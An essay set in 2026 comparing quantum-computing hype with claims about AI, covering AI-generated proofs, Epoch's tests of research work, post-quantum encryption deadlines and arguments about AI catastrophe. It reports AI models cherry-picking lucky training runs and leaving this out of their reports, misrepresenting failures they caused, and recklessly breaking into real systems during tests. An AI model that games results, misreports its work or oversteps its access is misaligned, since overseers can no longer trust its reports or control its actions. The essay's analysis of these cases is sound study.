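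A lack of evidence also counts more against a claim about present results than against a forecast. A bank with a real quantum advantage in bond trading could show that the gain survives a fair comparison, and would have every reason to. HSBC announced a 34% gain without such a comparison, which counted heavily against its claim. Nobody can decisively test a grand forecast for 2035 today, even if it is true.

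Repeated exaggeration is weaker evidence against a field than it seems. In the first case, ten independent examples would lower the 30% to 20%. But companies copy one another's slogans and answer to the same investors, so ten press releases may provide little more evidence than one.

Nobody can estimate the missing rates from one field, especially one whose outcome is still unknown. That would require listing many technologies, recording how much their promoters exaggerated early on, and seeing which ones worked. People who argue from history tend to skip this. Aaronson mentions aircraft, nuclear power and ordinary computers, which all succeeded, while a commenter who doubted him mentions fusion and flying cars.

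The claim that general AI is near again looks more like the first case. AI companies need enormous sums of money, so they would talk up their progress whether general AI were three years away or thirty. Their exaggeration is therefore weak evidence that general AI is far off.

This does not mean that a listener should believe them. The calculation assumes that the 30% came from somewhere other than the companies' own statements. Suppose someone thought general AI had a 10% chance of arriving within five years, then raised that estimate to 30% because several chief executives sounded confident. If that person learns that chief executives sound confident whether or not the technology is close, the estimate should return to about 10%. Someone who reached 30% by studying what the systems can do has almost no reason to lower it.

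## Whether AI results pass the tests applied to quantum claims

In his September 2024 talk to American and Indian security officials, Aaronson described quantum computing and AI as opposites. Quantum theorists had known since the mid-1990s what a large quantum computer could do, and engineers were racing to build one. In AI, he said, "practice is wildly ahead of theory". Companies had built impressive systems mostly by making neural networks bigger and training them on more data, and scientists were racing to explain why this worked so well.

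People can therefore test present AI directly. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot can find the mistakes in a tax return can give it one to check. People can't test Shor's algorithm this way, because no quantum computer can yet run it on numbers large enough to be of practical use, but anyone with enough mathematics can read the proof.

*The vast world of quantum advantage* defines an advantage as predictable if there is enough evidence that, once the necessary technology exists, it will do things fundamentally beyond ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm comes close to that standard. Claims about future AI have no comparable mathematical support. No theorem shows, for example, that a language model of a certain size will be able to run a company. A model's errors in predicting text do fall fairly smoothly as researchers use more computing power to train it. But this is a pattern in past models,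 and researchers can't tell from it which abilities will appear next or when the pattern will stop.

Today's AI arrived before the theory did, so the lack of a theory is not evidence that general AI is far away. But without a theory, a forecast about AI needs other support.

### Adapting the five tests

Critics of quantum hype put five questions to a claim, and all of them carry over to AI with some changes.

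| For a quantum computer | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Did it beat the best classical method? | Did it beat the best person or existing tool? |
| Did the comparison cover the whole task? | Did people supply the main idea or repair the result? |
| Is there a reason to expect the gain to grow with the problem? | Is there a reason to expect the same success on other kinds of task? |
| Can anyone check the output? | Can a proof checker confirm it, or can experts grade it without knowing who produced it? |
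| Who profits from the claim? | Who profits from the claim? |

Kapit and colleagues argue that separate groups should handle the quantum and classical sides of a comparison, because a quantum team has little motive to try hard to show that its own device is useless. An AI company has the same problem when it chooses which people or tools to compare its model with.

Results are easier to check in some parts of AI than in most of quantum computing. According to *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), a quantum computer's output is useful only if a computer can efficiently check it or another quantum computer can reproduce it. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof line by line with Lean, a program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in English, but that usually takes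 far less work than reading the proof.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted that the company's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture "during the world cup final". Aaronson recounts that the tweet included the counterexample.

The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules built from polynomials, such as the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). This rule can be undone, because if the results are u and v, then y = v and x = u − v². It also scales small areas by a factor called the Jacobian determinant, which in this case is 1 everywhere. The rule that turns x into x² scales small lengths by 2x, which varies with x. That rule can't be undone from the result alone, because 2 and −2 both become 4. The conjecture was that whenever the factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can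 undo the rule.

To disprove this, it is enough to find one rule that has a constant factor but sends two different points to the same place. Fable's counterexample does this for three variables. It also settles the question for any larger number, since one can add variables that the rule leaves unchanged. A student with algebra software can check it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, so Fable did more than try a huge number of candidates.

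The result does well on almost every test. Mathematicians had had 87 years to find a counterexample, so Fable did not beat a weak rival. A friend of Alpöge's suggested the problem, but that was a small contribution because the problem was already famous. Alpöge works for the company that sells Fable, but readers don't have to take his word for anything. The result is weakest as evidence about other tasks, because one counterexample shows little about how Fable would do on another conjecture and even less about how well it would manage a hospital.

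### True theorems, wrong headlines

Other mathematical results have been just as real but have reached the public as something larger.

In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can start out smooth and develop a singularity in a finite time, meaning that some quantity grows without limit and the equations break down. The proof requires a smooth outside force on the fluid and leaves open the case without one. According to Aaronson, the proof was 166 pages long, passed the Lean proof checker, and used at least $15 million worth of computing, about fifteen times the prize for solving the problem.

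Early rumours held that OpenAI had solved the equations. Strassler explained that this would have meant understanding turbulence, one of the oldest problems in science. OpenAI had instead proved an important fact about the solutions, which doesn't tell an engineer how air will swirl behind a wing. Strassler added that finding one flow that breaks down is much easier than proving that no flow ever does. Both sides have a reasonable case in the dispute over whether the result counts as solving the Millennium Problem. The official wording allows an outside force in a proof of breakdown, but many mathematicians cared most about the version without one.

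It is also unclear how much of the work the AI did. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and his account of their part in the solution differs substantially from OpenAI's. Both sides agree that the proof builds on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pioneered in recent years. The dispute over credit doesn't affect the theorem's validity, but the known facts don't support citing it as proof that AI can solve a great problem unaided.

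Reporters made a larger mistake in October, when OpenAI proved that the theory of the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. Many news reports credited OpenAI with proving the mass gap, a different result that would earn a Millennium Prize. The theory describes particles called gluons, which have no mass in its equations but in nature are always stuck inside heavier clumps. If the theory is right, its lightest possible clump must have some minimum mass above zero, which physicists call the mass gap.

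The prize also requires a proof that the theory is consistent, but Strassler thinks such a proof is a long way from proving the mass gap. He wrote that a proof that gluons are confined would deserve a "WOW!", while most experts would greet OpenAI's proof with a raised eyebrow. In this case the media exaggerated, whereas HSBC itself left out its researchers' doubts about bond trading.

One of the newest results needs the least correction. In November 2026, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean can check both versions, but a person reading one line a second without sleep would need about 200 days for the longer one and 21 hours for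 the shorter one.

The AI theorems are almost the reverse of many quantum claims, because their strong point is that they can be checked. People mostly go wrong when they describe what a theorem means. Hagar counts more than forty announcements of quantum advantage since 2018, over thirty of them from Google, IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ, and argues that they do poorly on verifiability in particular.

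A proof that passes a checker may still be hard to use. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of simple equations. The conjecture holds that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, had worked on it since about 2009. After the release, she spent weeks trying to understand the proof with Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and other specialists. Lean had already confirmed that the proof was correct, but they could not get an idea to use elsewhere from that check.

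### The proof that did not kill quantum supremacy

On 8 November 2026, Aaronson used *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) to correct errors about both quantum computing and AI. Turturean and colleagues had proved a conjecture that Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis made in 2009. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead".

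The conjecture is about polynomials and doesn't mention quantum computers. It concerns a polynomial that takes a long string of bits (0s and 1s) and always gives a number between 0 and 1. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of bits it multiplies together in any one term. Under the conjecture, if the degree is low and the result varies a good deal from one input to another, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence, meaning that changing that bit tends to change the result.

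The condition about variation is necessary. The average of a million bits has degree 1, and no single bit affects it much. But for random bits, the average is nearly always within about a tenth of a percentage point of one half, so it hardly varies.

The link to quantum computing comes from a 1998 paper by Robert Beals and colleagues. They showed that if a quantum algorithm looks at its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the algorithm as follows:

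1. Find the most influential bit in the polynomial.
2. Look up that bit and put its value into the polynomial.
3. Repeat until no remaining bit has much influence.

At that point the conjecture implies that the result barely varies, so for most inputs the computer can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm was to output "yes".

The proof shows that the most influential bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d. For a quantum algorithm that takes 10 looks, d can be 20, which guarantees an influence of only about one in 64 million. Because this guarantee is so weak, the theorem allows a quantum computer to save a great many looks even for these problems. It rules out savings that grow faster than any fixed power of T.

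Aaronson and Ambainis had conjectured that such savings didn't exist, so the proof ruled out nothing they had expected quantum computers to do. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, and simulations of molecules generally don't involve looking things up in a long input. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had found a search problem on which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer lookups than an ordinary one, even with random input. Domingos later posted a partial correction: "or maybe not".

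The theorem passes the checking test easily. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about a human attempt to prove the conjecture, which turned out to be wrong. This time the proof had a Lean certificate, and experts had gone through the argument and written a clear account of it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he announced it, but his former postdoc Supartha Podder and two students soon produced a five-page one. Aaronson thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years, so the AI proved it sooner, which is a lesser achievement than proving something people never could.

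The claim about which AI did the work is much harder to judge. Physical Superintelligence, the start-up behind the result, credits its own research "harness", software that organises a model's work, running on an unreleased version of Claude. Aaronson didn't know how much the harness had contributed. Even a flawless theorem wouldn't show that the harness was useful, so a customer considering buying it would want to see the same model attempt the problem without it.

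Aaronson made a small error of this kind himself. In September he included a partial result on the same conjecture in a list of recent successes by or with AI. He then learned from Jordan Docter, a coauthor, that people had done the work and had used AI only for proofreading and other incidental help. It is easy to credit AI with human work when AI results arrive every day.

### Inventing a training method

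The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on less tidy work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test of whether AI could invent a new way of training AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Each model had to devise a technique, program it, run the experiments and report the results.

Epoch compared the AIs' techniques with one from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper. Each AI's score was the share of SDPO's improvement that its technique achieved. For example, if SDPO raised a model's performance from 50 points to 60, a technique that reached 51.5 would score 15%.

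Sol scored 15%. It would score 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and part of its gain came from methods that weren't permitted. The technique also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). If chance alone moves each run's score by about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points better than a typical one. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

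Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match it because they had trouble implementing the method. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several poor experiments.

The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a human idea that worked well enough to publish. Many researchers with the same computing time would also fail to invent something as good, and nobody publishes those failures. The test, which covers only one invention, shows that these models fell well short of a successful human project, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

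### Doing Epoch's own work

In its other test, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders scored each model by the percentage of items it met on a list of what they would expect from an Epoch employee. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

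Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing anyone. The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a trial experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models.

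Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. Two Claude models did reach contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre.

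Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI ability with roughly equal scores. But they were 17 points apart on real work, a difference that a buyer relying on the index would have missed.

Epoch doesn't sell AI models, which makes it a better judge than the companies that do. It is not perfectly disinterested, because OpenAI paid it to create an earlier set of mathematics problems. Its staff might also grade an AI more strictly because it could take their jobs. Blind grading would help with that bias, but it is hard to arrange when graders can recognize the AI's style.

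A Princeton-led group had the same difficulty in a study of open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the group gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The group acknowledges that these reviewers knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' records support the rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of one budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

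Even OpenAI's own figures are mixed, though the company has an incentive to report strong results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was highest for monitoring training runs, at 79%, and only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

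### From checkable tasks to general ability

AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still spoil a small experiment by setting a limit too low. Part of the explanation is that a proof checker such as Lean can reject wrong answers automatically. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof per attempt. With 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can discard the failures. If the model wrote 500 business plans instead, about five might be good, but someone would have to read them all and might not recognise the good ones until the businesses had succeeded or failed.

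Epoch's training-method test falls between these cases. It produced a numerical score, so in a sense it was easy to check. But each new idea needed an expensive training run, so the models couldn't try thousands of them. Luck also affected the score, so results from the ideas they did try could mislead a careless reader.

A famous conjecture also has an exact criterion for success, but people who ask for a report or a chart rarely give one. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. If so, having one AI grade another's open-ended work is a poor substitute for Lean's proof checking.

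Published successes also don't show how often AI fails. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing. He assumed the company must have tried it, though he couldn't know. A company that publishes 300 solved problems may have attempted 400 or 40,000, and its model would be far less reliable at mathematics in the second case.

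The mathematics is still relevant to general AI, because most of the models that prove theorems are general-purpose. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra is therefore strong at both, but computers can check much of the work in both subjects automatically, so doing well at them is weaker evidence about work that needs a person's judgement.

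Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has made one of the more careful claims that general AI is almost here. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he defined general AI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In November he wrote that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, but called it "jagged" because it was still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs.

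Mollick had used Fable before its release, and his examples are impressive. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games that ran on the first try. He also told it to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

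Anyone with the keyboard can see whether the games work. Nobody can tell for a year whether the newsletter succeeds, and a good first issue doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, without comparing them blind with an expert's. Epoch's November test is better on both counts because it set a standard for its tasks and compared the models with what it expects of staff. The same Fable 5.2 fell short of that standard every time. However, 11 or so tasks from one research group can't show how a model would do at most intellectual work. Both results are consistent with a model that is very good at many tasks but not yet reliable enough to do them unsupervised.

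The models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the testing organisation METR). Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right the first time, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

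## Whether warnings about AI resemble warnings about code-breaking quantum computers

AI's rapid progress makes general AI look nearer, but it doesn't settle whether general AI would be dangerous. Most quantum hype is a poor guide to that question, because a bank's failed quantum trial hurts nobody. However, a large enough quantum computer would be a serious danger, because it would break much of the encryption people now use. Governments have spent years preparing for such a machine without knowing when anyone will build it.

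### Secrets stolen now and read later

LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025), in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, note that billions of internet users rely on a small set of encryption algorithms. The public-key algorithms do two main jobs. In key establishment, two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line, then use it to scramble everything else they send. With a digital signature, the sender of a message or software update attaches a number that only the sender could have calculated but anyone can check. Shor's algorithm would break the usual versions of both, but not the ciphers that scramble the data once both sides have the key. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) believes that the ciphers it approves, at the usual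 strength of 128 bits or more, can stay in use.

An attacker can't forge a signature, for example to send out fake software updates, until the quantum computer exists. Attacks on key establishment can begin today, because the attacker can record the opening exchange and the encrypted traffic now and work out the key years later. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already harvesting data. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends its customers' passport images and facial scans to a firm that verifies identities. The facial scans could still be misused years later, because customers can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

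Cryptographers often judge the urgency with a sum associated with Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo. They add the years needed to replace the encryption to the years the secrets must last, and compare the total with the years until a code-breaking quantum computer arrives. Suppose a hospital needs 8 years to replace its encryption and must keep each record secret for 10. If it starts in January 2027, it sends its last vulnerable record at the end of 2034, and that record must stay secret until the end of 2044. A machine that arrives at any time in those 18 years could expose records that must still be secret. If it arrived in January 2041, for example, those would be the records sent from January 2031 to the end of 2034.

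Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) puts mainstream estimates of the machine's arrival at 5 to 20 years away, so the hospital is late by most of them. If it waits five years for better information, its total rises to 23 years, which is late by all of them. Eight years may also be too short for changing encryption, since NIST found that earlier changes took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full use.

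The calculation doesn't account for how few keys an attacker could break. Even the cheapest published design would take 3.14 days to break one RSA key, so it could break only about 116 a year. Its owners would presumably start with diplomatic cables and weapons designs, and never get to most people's old shopping records.

### What governments did without a date

In May 2022 the Biden administration set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk from federal systems as feasible by 2035. NIST did not publish its first three post-quantum encryption standards until August 2024. ML-KEM, for key establishment, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on lattice problems. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint.

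In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting earlier deadlines for the most sensitive civilian systems (White House, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The order warns that adversaries may collect data now and decrypt it later, but it gives no date for a quantum computer that could do this. In October NIST published its final plan for retiring the old encryption methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will first "deprecate" them, which means users may continue at their own risk, and later forbid them under its standards, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

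| Deadline | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms | Mondaq |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive civilian federal systems must use post-quantum key establishment | White House |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old public-key methods | Help Net Security |
| End of 2031 | The most sensitive civilian federal systems must use post-quantum signatures | White House |
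| After 2035 | NIST forbids the old public-key methods | Help Net Security |

The order also told regulators to propose a rule that would hold federal contractors to the end of 2030. Britain wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. The European Union's target for critical infrastructure is 2030, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

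Even the faster US schedule leaves some secrets at risk, because no deadline can protect data that attackers have already copied. If an agency meets the 2030 deadline on its last day, a quantum computer could still expose data it sent shortly before then that must stay secret until 2040. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

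On 3 December 2026 NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with critical systems. It plans to bring forward its dates for retiring the old methods but hasn't yet announced new ones.

### Critics of quantum hype who wanted the switch

Some of the strongest critics of quantum marketing also urged this precaution. In November 2025, in the post that attacked IonQ, Aaronson wrote that for several years he had been telling anyone paranoid about security to look into switching. He thought it unjustified to be nearly certain that a code-breaking machine would arrive within three to five years, but just as unjustified to be nearly certain that Bitcoin and secure websites were safe for the next five. He compared confidence in their safety to most physicists' belief in 1938 that nuclear weapons were decades away, and to his own belief in 2015 that an AI able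 to pass for human in a reasonable test was too.

In December 2025 Aaronson issued a stronger warning, again with a nuclear comparison. In early 1939 the physicists Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner openly published their explanation of how a uranium nucleus splits. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, but sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson expected that people who estimate the size of a code-breaking quantum computer would also stop publishing at some point, and said they might already have stopped. He called this "the clearest warning that I can offer in public right now" about the urgency of switching.

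If he is right, a lack of alarming papers is not reassuring. But his prediction is hard to test, because secret progress can look like no progress from the outside. A commenter doubted that secrecy would help, since anyone able to build such a machine could surely work out how to use it. Companies, at least, had not stopped publishing by 2026, when teams at Google and Alice & Bob were still releasing ever lower estimates.

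In the parable Aaronson published in April 2026, the wolf was a code-breaking quantum computer. He complained that when he finally warned about it, people accused him of crying wolf. In the comments, he said he tells anyone who asks that quantum computers would eventually break the internet if nobody fixed it, but that fixes are available and it won't happen tomorrow. He added that listeners often gave this no more weight than whatever Michio Kaku had told them.

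Jaques likewise wants people to switch encryption without waiting for a clear milestone. Even Gourianov, who called the industry a bubble, played down the threat of code-breaking by arguing that people could change their encryption, and that argument is reassuring only if they actually change it.

### Attacks on the replacement

The precaution works only if the new encryption is secure. Two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, the candidate that failed in 2022, in 62 minutes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had worked for 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed signature method that had survived two years of expert review, and had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. For a key with 128 bits of strength, the work drops from 2¹²⁸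 steps to 2⁶⁴.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an unreleased Claude model had found for the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explained that some of the main replacements people had been adopting were therefore not really "post-quantum", although the attack was apparently too slow to use.

Both halves of that sentence can be true because the result concerns how the number of steps in an attack grows with the size of the problem, n. Cryptographers had hoped that the steps needed to attack a lattice problem would grow roughly like 2ⁿ, so that doubling n from 256 to 512 would square the number. The new algorithm's steps grow more like n^(log n), which the same doubling multiplies by only about 131,000. But the real exponent is many times larger than log n. If it were 16 times larger, the attack would need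 2¹⁰²⁴ steps at n = 256, the size the standards use.

A panel of 21 researchers, some of whom had received the results two weeks early, reviewed them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. The new method helps most as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but could not say whether improvements would ever threaten real systems.

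It advised continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer operations. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems whose owners can replace a failed method quickly. NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

Many people had panicked before they could read any of this. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson said on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at one or both of the leading AI labs. He later added that these were only rumours, and three days afterwards he wrote that the breakthrough he actually knew about would not endanger systems in use. Posts on X exaggerated his words anyway, and Aaronson had helped to start the kind of story he had spent twenty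 years correcting.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi then asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to say that cryptocurrencies were safe. When Anthropic published the results, it said they had no practical consequences for today's security, but the speculation had already been running for days.

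### How the AI danger differs

Cryptographers can describe every step of a quantum attack. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would derive the private key from the public one, and the attacker would then read the messages. Theorists can estimate how many qubits and days this would take, although no machine capable of it exists. Nobody can describe a route to an AI catastrophe in the same detail. People who fear one can explain how a system might pursue its goal by means its makers never wanted, or might help someone make a pandemic virus. But these accounts include steps that nobody has measured, such as whether people would notice in time and could still switch the system off. A quantum computer also breaks a key only when someone directs it to, whereas people fear AI partly because it might act without such an instruction.

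The remedies differ even more. Organisations can install new encryption before the quantum computer exists, and cryptographers can attack it in the meantime, which is how they found the flaw in SIKE before it was widely used. AI developers can test their models, monitor them and train them to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards catch many problems in today's systems, but nobody can try them on a superintelligence in advance, and success with a weaker model may not carry over. Lattice-based encryption isn't guaranteed to work either, because nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve lattice problems quickly. But when the lattice result appeared, engineers had other methods available, whereas there is no equivalent list of standards for controlling a superintelligence.

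Mosca's sum works for encryption because people have a fair idea of how long the change will take and how long their secrets must last. For AI, nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, or whether anyone can. If it takes 15 years and the superintelligence arrives in 10, work that begins today is already late. Not knowing the date is a reason to begin early in both cases, but for AI it is much less clear what work to begin.

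AI also has a rough counterpart to stolen data. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people keep copies. The company can't recall those copies if someone later finds a way to make the model dangerous.

Preparing for code-breaking quantum computers is fairly cheap. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian federal systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that the upgrades are not always easy, cheap or quick, and some equipment will need replacing. But if nobody ever builds such a computer, the government will have bought encryption it did not strictly need, and citizens will barely have noticed. The work may be useful even then. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic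 systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Organisations that have listed where they use encryption, and made it easy to replace, will be better prepared if an ordinary computer breaks one of their methods.

Some precautions against AI require giving up much more than others. Keeping a model off the open internet during a hacking test sacrifices little. Strassler's proposed ban on general AI would mean giving up whatever medicines, discoveries and income the technology would have produced, and governments would have to enforce it on one another. Evidence strong enough to justify better testing may be far too weak to justify a ban. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who thought optimists about AI tend to join AI companies, made a modest request in Barfield's report, saying that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would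 put some time into planning for it.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Kersting, the Darmstadt researcher, accused AI companies in March 2025 of promoting themselves by calling their technology dangerous. In his parody, an executive says that "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", adds that the genie is already out of the bottle, and offers to make the sacrifice of running it for everyone, which leaves everyone else dependent on the executive. The charge is plausible, because investors can take a warning that a product could overturn the world as a sign that the product is powerful, and lawmakers may respond by writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

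Kersting said he could understand the worry about an AI that its makers can no longer stop from pursuing a goal, but he expected computers to take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do. He was far more concerned about harm from existing AI, such as discrimination.

His charge can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped to invent modern AI, has spent his career mainly at a university. Nielsen turned down further involvement in OpenAI. They may still gain attention or research grants by warning about AI, but they could have made much more money by building it and keeping quiet about the dangers.

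A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. Firms that sell post-quantum products profit from fear of quantum computers, as do the consultants and lawyers who advise on the deadlines. Promoters of IonQ's shares used Aaronson's remark about Shor's algorithm because an approaching threat made the company sound valuable. These motives don't make RSA any safer, and anyone who distrusts the sellers can read Shor's proof. There is no such proof for AI catastrophe, so listeners rely more on the speaker's judgement, and the speaker's motives matter more.

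The marketing charge only partly fits the lattice episode. Anthropic had recently gone public, and a week of headlines about its model's abilities probably helped it. But it gave outside experts the results in advance and announced that they threatened nobody, which a company trying to sell fear would be unlikely to do. Its critics also had interests. Mert Mumtaz, who called the affair a "nothingburger", runs a company that serves the Solana cryptocurrency, and people who own cryptocurrency lose money when others doubt its encryption.

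### What the break-ins of 2026 show

No quantum computer has yet broken a key that anyone relied on. The harm so far is that spies are storing encrypted data they hope to read one day. AI has produced more incidents to examine. In 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems while their developers were testing them. In some of these tests, the developers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

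A human made the mistake, which makes the incidents less sinister than the word "escape" suggests. A person told that every server in sight was part of an exercise might also have attacked the wrong one. However, Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Better network settings would have prevented the break-ins but would not have made the models less reckless.

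The incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can break into real computers, that they will sometimes do it when nobody wanted them to, and that competent companies can fail to prevent it. People used to dismiss these claims. The incidents also support one step in the argument for catastrophe, which is that a system can pursue an ordinary goal by harmful means.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the remaining steps. The models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the cases it reviewed. The incidents didn't show a system resisting its developers' efforts to shut it down or gathering power for later use. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would also expect accidents like these from careless setups and software that goes too far to complete a task, so the accidents alone shouldn't change that person's mind very much.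 Repeated break-ins after the developers had fixed their tests, or attempts to hide break-ins, would be stronger evidence.
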